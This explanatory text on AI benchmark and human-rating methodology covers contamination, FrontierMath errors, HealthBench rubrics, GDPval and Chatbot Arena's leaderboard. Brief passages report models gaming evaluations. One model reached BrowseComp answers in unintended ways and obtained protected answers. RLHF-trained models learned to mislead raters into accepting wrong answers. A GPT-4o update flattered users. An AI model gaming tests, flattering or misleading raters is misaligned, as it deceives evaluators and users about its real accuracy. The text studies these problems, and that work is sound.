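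Contaminated questions might be easier than the others, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. That lowers the overall HLE score by only 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points, but the scores of leading models are sometimes that close. Blocking one site doesn't remove copies in papers and blogs. The researchers also found that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools couldn't read them. The rates for Perplexity therefore don't apply to every agent.

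Evaluators can't avoid the problem by switching search off for BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure facts on the web. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved check found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The check found 11 such answers in the multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, the new check found three more cases than the old one, and Anthropic marked them wrong. In some cases, the model also obtained protected answers.

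The effect on the score was tiny, but the original check had missed these cases, and outsiders couldn't have found them without the transcripts. Han and colleagues recommend that developers report which sources they blocked, and published the full logs of their own experiments. Private questions are a stronger defence. Epoch AI lets models search the web during FrontierMath because the problems aren't online and looking up mathematical papers is part of the work.

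### Whether private tests last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks, 56 public and 4 private. It defines a test as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from that ceiling, the test has only stagnated.

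Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with SE, the standard error of that gap. The researchers count a test as highly saturated if S is 0.7 or more, and 29 of the 60 tests were. Public and private tests had similar scores, and the researchers concluded that hiding the questions doesn't prevent saturation.

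That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With only four private tests, the study could have missed a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share of saturated private tests would run from about 7% to 93%.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers treated a test with n items as if it had only √n. If the top score on a 1,000-item test is 92% and the fifth-highest is 88%, the calculation uses about 32 items and gives S = 0.75, or high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the gap is three standard errors and S is close to zero. Using the full number of items changed the ranking of tests by saturation very little, but only 18% of tests stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

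However saturation is measured, a private test can saturate because models have learned to do what it tests. Secrecy keeps memorised answers from raising the score, so a high score is better evidence of ability, but it isn't meant to stop models from improving. FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly solved while most of its problems stayed private. Builders who want a test to last need harder questions, more questions or regular replacements. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age. They also found that larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly because the index divides by the standard error.

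### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping test questions secret also hides mistakes in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. It had revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all 350, and companies had been reporting scores on the test for a year and a half.

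Outsiders found many of the mistakes in HLE and SWE-bench because they could read the questions. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, and one of those also contained a mistake. Epoch had marked several models wrong even though they gave the right answer to the problem as written. Even if every problem had been public, few outsiders would have checked many of them, because a hard one can take a specialist days.

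A small public sample can reveal a high error rate without exposing the rest of the test. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of 12 has a more than 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be random because builders who choose the examples will tend to pick the ones they trust most. Twelve problems can be enough to detect a high error rate, but estimating the rate precisely takes a larger sample.

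Builders can invite reviewers to check the private questions, provided they have no stake in the scores and agree to keep the questions confidential. In October 2026, Epoch began auditing other organisations' tests under the name Benchmark Reviews (announced in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Builders can also publish old questions whenever they replace them. Developers may then train on those questions, but outsiders can check the reference answers behind earlier scores and judge how far to trust the questions that are still private.

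## Collecting human ratings of open-ended answers

Many requests have no single correct answer. Two good letters to a landlord may not share a sentence, so a program can't grade a model's letter by matching it against a reference answer. Evaluators can instead ask people, called raters, to judge how good the letter is.

If a question has no reference answer, a model cannot have memorised one. But it may have trained on the prompt, a popular response to it, or the scoring guide, if the test's builders published it. Raters also make mistakes, some of which consistently favour certain models.

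### A rating protocol

Suppose a housing charity wants to compare two models for answering tenants' questions. It should draw its prompts at random from real enquiries, say 200 from the past month, and remove personal details. Prompts that staff make up tend to be clearer than those tenants write. Recent enquiries are also less likely to be in either model's training data.

The charity then needs raters who can judge the qualities it cares about. Tenants can tell whether a reply is clear, but a housing adviser is more likely to spot a wrong notice period. The instructions should explain what makes a good reply, whether raters must look up facts, and how to weigh a legal mistake against clumsy wording. If two raters first try the instructions on the same 20 replies, their disagreements will show which parts are unclear.

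Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, because they may favour a company they like. Removing the names isn't always enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, in which graders might have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its first-person phrasing. Grok occasionally named itself. The researchers kept these clues because removing them would have altered the work they were evaluating. Raters may also favour whichever reply they read first, so each model's reply should come first in half of the comparisons.

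Several raters should judge each reply independently. If every rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Extra raters help much less if they all make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone. When raters disagree about a fact, a senior adviser can look it up, but the charity should keep all the votes on tone because forcing a consensus would hide a real difference between readers.

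The charity should also report a margin of error that accounts for the tendency of judgments on the same prompt to be similar. It has 600 judgments, three per prompt. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is ±4.0 points if all 600 are independent and ±6.9 points if the three raters always agree. Bootstrapping whole prompts, each with all its ratings, gives the right margin for the data.

### Scales, comparisons and rubrics

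Evaluators mostly use three rating formats.

| Format | What the rater does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Scores each response, for example from 1 to 5 | Can show that every response is poor | Raters use the numbers differently |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses or calls a tie | Makes small differences easier to judge | Can't show whether both responses are poor |
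| Itemised rubric | Marks each criterion on a list as met or not met | Explains why a response got its score | Misses anything that isn't on the list |

If one rater gives mostly 4s and another gives mostly 3s, a model can get a higher average just because the lenient rater scored it. Having every rater score both models solves this, because each rater's leniency then affects both averages. Pairwise comparisons also avoid the problem, and public leaderboards use large numbers of them to rank models. But readers can't tell from a 60% win rate whether a model is slightly or far better than its rival, or whether its losing answers were harmless or dangerous.

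Rubrics take the most work to prepare, since an expert has to decide in advance what a good response to each prompt must contain. After that, raters with less expertise or a model grader can apply them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators often judge a rating protocol by how often its raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because even raters who answered at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

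κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the two raters would agree if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

The table shows two pairs of raters who each judged 100 replies. Both pairs agreed 80% of the time.

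| | Each rater says "good" 50% of the time | Each rater says "good" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "bad" | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6 | (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11 |

The second pair never agreed that a reply was bad, so their ratings are no use for finding bad replies. Kappa can also be low when raters are competent but nearly every reply is good, because a few disagreements then lower it a lot. Evaluators should therefore report kappa along with raw agreement and how often raters used each label.

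Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, ordered scales and missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

Reports of agreement between graders should also include intervals. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, compared a physician's severity grades with those of machine graders. The grades matched on 14 of 20 facts (70%, 95% interval 48% to 86%). Weighted kappa was 0.63, but its interval ran from 0.32 to 0.86, which covers weak to excellent agreement.

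### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to judge whole pieces of professional work. They chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy and recruited people with at least four years' experience (14 on average). Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% were selected to write tasks.

These experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five.

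The first results came from 220 tasks, whose prompts and reference files the researchers also published. Graders from the relevant occupation received the request, the files, and unlabelled work by a model and a human expert, and ranked the work. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at every task, which gave 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

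Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work that experts rated as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The 95% margin of error on that figure is between ±2.2 points, which assumes all the comparisons were independent, and ±6.6 points, which assumes the nine comparisons on each task always agreed. It is therefore unclear whether the model's true rate was below 50%.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement. The researchers considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores were ordered (loss, tie, win). That is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores. If graders preferred the model half the time and there were no ties, 71% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.42. Chance agreement also varies between models. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and graders who picked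 it at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. Chance may therefore explain part of the higher agreement the researchers found for weaker models.

A win rate also doesn't measure how serious the losses are. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic". In another 23%, they thought GPT-5 should have won.

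Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By then the 220 public tasks had been available for months, so some models may have been trained on them. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include a GDPval score. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models' work could replace the human work as the standard for comparison. This would leave room for further improvement, but the score would no longer compare models with people.

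The prompts provide the full context, and the model gets one attempt without asking questions, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can do 85% of these experts' jobs. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to grade responses in 5,000 health conversations. It has 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped create it. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, if a rubric has three criteria for desirable behavior worth 8, 5 and 4 points, and one for harmful behavior worth −6, a response that meets the first two and the harmful one scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 17 ≈ 41%.

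GPT-4.1 marks which criteria each response meets. OpenAI compared the model's marks with physicians' and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 responses and got almost the same result.

OpenAI reported early scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. Physicians also wrote their own responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the responses of models from September 2024 by editing them, but that GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians by April 2025. Progress on the test has since slowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra a length-adjusted score of 58.3, compared with 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks the test is nearing a "noise ceiling",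 where disagreement and error in the grading hide further improvement.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians scored 43.7 with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. About a third of the conversations came from physicians trying to find models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for models than for people. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 64.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI tested itself.

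### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would be expected to agree by chance in 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. The observed agreement of about 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

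Removing the votes of the seven most unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 points, so a few outliers weren't the cause. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Uncertain evidence may add little disagreement because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. Clearer prompts could reduce disagreement, but these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of its variation.

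Some of the remaining disagreement between raters may reflect differences in values. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the causes of disagreement. One physician may think a response should send a patient to hospital, while another worries more about needless emergency visits. If an evaluator treats the first view as correct, a model whose answer matches the second physician's judgment loses points without having made a medical error. Reporting the split, or separate results for each group of raters, preserves this information.

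Raters can also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from individual inconsistency and how much from stable differences of opinion.

Agreement between raters can also depend on which model they are rating. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians judged the same responses. Agreement was low in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Average agreement across all models would hide that some models' scores are much less certain than others.

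### Errors that a rubric misses

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical rubrics detect serious mistakes. They had another model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of o3's responses while leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered responses. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

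The rubrics often gave both versions the same score. On HealthBench, the original response scored higher than the one with the planted error with probability 0.599, counting ties as half (chance is 0.5). HealthBench Professional did even worse, possibly because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 on HealthBench. The original scored higher most of the time for only three of the 13 error types. Reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses mattered, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well.

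A rubric can reliably catch only the errors its author thought of. If no criterion mentions the dose, a response with a hundredfold overdose can still earn full marks. Broad criteria such as "is medically accurate" don't solve this, because the grader then has to know the facts. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for known types of error, the rubrics caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, but they also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated.

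### Length, confidence and flattery

A confident tone can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Crowd workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones.

Raters also like responses that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. Participants rated responses that took their side as higher in quality and trusted the model more. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because the flattery is in the response itself.

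Presentation affects ratings too. On GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, especially the formatting, raised its win rate by 5 points. Some of that gain was deserved, since a client would also object to a slide with text cut off. But an evaluator can't tell from the win rate alone whether a report won because it was neater or because it was more accurate.

Length also raises scores on rubrics, because a longer response has more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts HealthBench scores, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter responses. The table shows the effect on three models.

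| Model | Average length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The length adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last. Discouraging padding is reasonable, but a fixed penalty also lowers the score of a response that is longer because it includes a useful warning. When the ranking depends on the adjustment, as it does here, readers need both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, which OpenAI provides.

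### When models know more than their raters

Raters often can't judge answers outside their own field. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% of GPQA questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they would probably judge a model's answers to those questions poorly.

Training a model to please such raters can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. Training the models on human approval did not make them more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

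Experts face the same difficulty once models outperform them. The physicians on HealthBench Professional scored about 20 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. Expert ratings are still useful, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, and a panel knows more than any one of its members. But as a model improves, raters will miss a larger share of its remaining errors. A rater may also mark down a correct answer because it contradicts the rater's own mistaken belief.

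The simplest remedy is to give raters more time, and GDPval's graders had over an hour per comparison. Raters can also use tools to run code or look up cited studies. Farrow and colleagues tested an automated system that searched the web for evidence on each claim in a response, using 380 pairs of responses that the rubrics had scored equally. The system identified the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses, but nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong. A rater with this tool would catch more errors but would have many false alarms to check.

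A model can also write critiques to help raters. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained to write critiques caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Critiques help most when the rater can check each criticism, for instance by running the code, and less when the question is something like a disputed diagnosis.

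### Ratings as a training target

Developers also use human ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When evaluators later ask similar people which responses they prefer, they are measuring what the developer has already optimised.

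If raters reward flattery as well as quality, training can raise ratings by increasing either, and flattery may be easier to learn. A later test with the same kind of raters will show an improvement in both cases. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because the model has learned the raters' tastes rather than the answers to particular questions.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

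Developers can optimise for rubrics in the same way. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects that raised HealthBench scores by training models on rubrics, and another study in which such training made responses more complete but less factual. Developers can also use the scores to guide their work without training on the rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes using HealthBench to measure progress on the company's products. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert estimates that AI companies tune their models against about 50 priority tests, and outsiders can't tell which ones.

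Evaluators can check for this by pairing ratings with a measure that raters' tastes don't affect. After tenants compare replies from the two models, the housing charity could have an adviser check the legal facts in a random sample of winning and losing replies. If the winning replies contain more legal errors, the charity shouldn't choose a model on the tenants' ratings alone.

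## Public leaderboards built from human votes

Expert grading like GDPval's is slow and expensive. A public website can collect far more judgments at little cost if it gives visitors something in return, such as free access to the latest models. Chatbot Arena began doing this in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, now known as Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site collected more than 240,000 votes within its first year.

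### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site chooses which models appear and reveals their names only after the vote.

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a rating Rᵢ and assumes that

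P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

The 400 comes from the Elo system in chess. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so the operators fix one model's rating and measure the others against it. The site counts a clear vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

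The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that a single number describes a model's strength against every opponent and on every kind of prompt.

Small leads take many votes to confirm. The table shows how many direct votes between two models it takes, assuming no ties, for the 95% interval around the expected win rate to exclude 50%.

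| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | About 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | About 4,640 |
| 20 | 52.9% | About 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | About 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | About 45 |

For the 20-point lead, the calculation is 1.96² × 0.529 × 0.471 / 0.0288² ≈ 1,160 votes. Even with that many, a real 20-point lead would go undetected about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,400 votes. The site doesn't need this many for every pair, because votes against shared opponents also help. A customer choosing between two models 20 points apart should still expect voters to prefer the lower-rated one 47% of the time.

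### What fresh prompts solve

The main advantage of a live leaderboard over a fixed test is that developers can't train on questions visitors haven't written yet. This holds whether or not developers disclose their training data. The prompts also come from people using the models, rather than from a researcher's idea of what users want.

Visitors repeat each other's prompts, though. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, where many of the researchers worked. About 20% of the prompts were exact or near duplicates of others, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's, and a good sample of what the others will be like.

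The voters are volunteers, and their interests differ from those of the general public. Singh and colleagues cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is good at Russian could gain points without improving.

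Voters don't have to check facts, so someone who asks about a drug interaction may vote for the clearer answer even if it is wrong. The Next Web (2026) describes the ranking as a measure of what people prefer, not of factual correctness. Chiang and colleagues, however, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. That is reassuring about the models of early 2024, but it is weaker evidence about current models, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

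### Private testing

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues studied how much this and other policies affected the ranking. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find the unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles (the site's word for comparisons) between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them.

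"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified private variants on Chatbot Arena by asking anonymous models who made them. It attributed 27 to Meta, all tested shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. It found another 16 Meta variants on the site's leaderboard for images, and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Voters can ask the same question, so the models' anonymity is fragile.

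Private testing lets a developer try many variants and release the one with the best score. This inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each measured rating is the true rating plus a chance error, and the developer picks the variant with the most favorable error. With ten equally good variants and independent errors, the probability that all ten errors are below z standard errors is Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the probability that one normally distributed error is below z. This probability is one half when Φ(z) = 0.933, or z = 1.5, so the best of ten is overrated by more than 1.5 standard errors half the time. The average excess is 1.54 standard errors for ten variants and about 2 for 27.

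With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points, so choosing the best of ten adds about 17 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points and the gain is about 10. Either gain is small compared with the gap between a good and a poor model, but the ratings at the top of the ranking are close together.

Singh and colleagues showed this on the live site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance is enough to explain the 17-point difference. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance is a less likely explanation for that 38-point difference, but it can't be ruled out.

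Their simulations are less useful because the results depend on how much the variants differ in quality, which the researchers had to assume. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a rating of 1,417, then the second highest on the LMArena leaderboard. The rating belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

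LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. Many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its own rules.

Chance can't explain a fall of 30 places. Meta had found a style that voters liked, and the rating accurately measured their reaction. The score was misleading because readers thought it applied to the model they could download, and because many treated popularity with voters as a measure of general ability.

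### Unequal data and training on votes

Every battle sends a prompt to two developers, and the site decides which models appear most often. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Developers also receive more data when they add private variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

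To measure how training on such data affects performance, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena conversations. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
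|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score for college-level knowledge fell slightly. This is good evidence that training on a site's conversations can improve results on similar prompts without making a model more knowledgeable. It doesn't show how many points the model would gain on the live leaderboard, because the prompts were fixed and a model rather than human voters judged the answers. A frontier developer's model would also start from a much higher level and have less to gain.

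The site removes models too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47. The removals affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing a model can distort the ratings of the others. Suppose a model is weak in English but strong in Russian, and the site retires it just before Russian prompts become common. Its rating will stay low, and models that lost to it in English will keep the penalty for losing to a supposedly weak opponent. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The ratings can also become meaningless if removals split the models into groups with no opponents in common.

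### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena disputed most of these findings. It pointed out that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

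The operators calculated that selecting the best of 50 variants, each tested with 3,000 votes, would add only about 11 points. The standard-error calculation gives about 14, so their figure is plausible for equally good variants. They also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a model has 1,000 votes from before its release and a bias of 17 points, another 3,000 votes would reduce the bias to about 4, even if the old votes still count toward the rating.

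New votes can't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that voters really do like best. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is a fair defence if a developer wants to know which version of a chatbot people will enjoy, but not if readers use the ranking to decide which model gives the most accurate answers, because testing many variants selects for whatever wins votes.

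The rules have since become stricter. Starting in 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena labeled the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Under Arena's policy as updated on 30 April 2026, any score based on pre-release votes is preliminary. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the Maverick problem. Arena also reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings.

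The most important recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was to publish the score of every variant, and Arena hasn't adopted it. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and they receive its results privately. The policy also sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Readers therefore can't work out how much selection went into a rating, although the requirement for new votes limits the part that is due to luck.

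### Style control

Raters tend to favour long and neatly formatted answers. The operators introduced style control in August 2024 to separate this effect from the rest of a model's appeal. They add terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ − βx)/400)).

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers and β is the number of points voters award for it. For length, x is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The regression estimates every β and the ratings together from all the votes.

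Suppose one model's answer has 600 words and the other's has 300, so x = 300/900 = 1/3. If β is 105, the model with the longer answer gets a bonus of 35 points and wins 55% of the time against an equally good model. Ordinary ratings would put the wordier model about 35 points ahead, while ratings with style control would be the same for both.

After the adjustment for answer length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Much of the small models' success was therefore associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

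The regression doesn't separate the reasons voters prefer longer answers, so, like HealthBench's length penalty, it can penalise useful detail. It also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. It has no term for flattery or a confident tone, both of which a developer can add without making answers longer.

Arena now corrects for other biases in the same way. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. The operators added a term for each bias in May, when they began counting these votes. These chats have longer and harder prompts than the site's usual battles, so the extra votes also change what the leaderboard measures.

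### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on individual votes. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ratings exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in 50,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

This is a worst case, since the researchers chose which votes to remove. Losing the same number at random would rarely matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, which a margin of error would also show. It is a good reason to ignore which model is first when the intervals overlap, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether a model 100 points ahead is more popular. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written prompts, were more robust.

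A ranking is also easier to manipulate when the scores are close. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred dishonest votes could change the top of the ranking, and other work in which attackers recognised models by their answers and voted accordingly. A company would have an obvious motive to do this. Arena screens for bots, limits votes from each internet address and looks for suspicious voting patterns. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the operators clean the data before releasing it. Singh and colleagues also warn that developers know the code names of their own unreleased models and when testing begins, which could help a developer that wanted to cheat.

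### The business of ranking models

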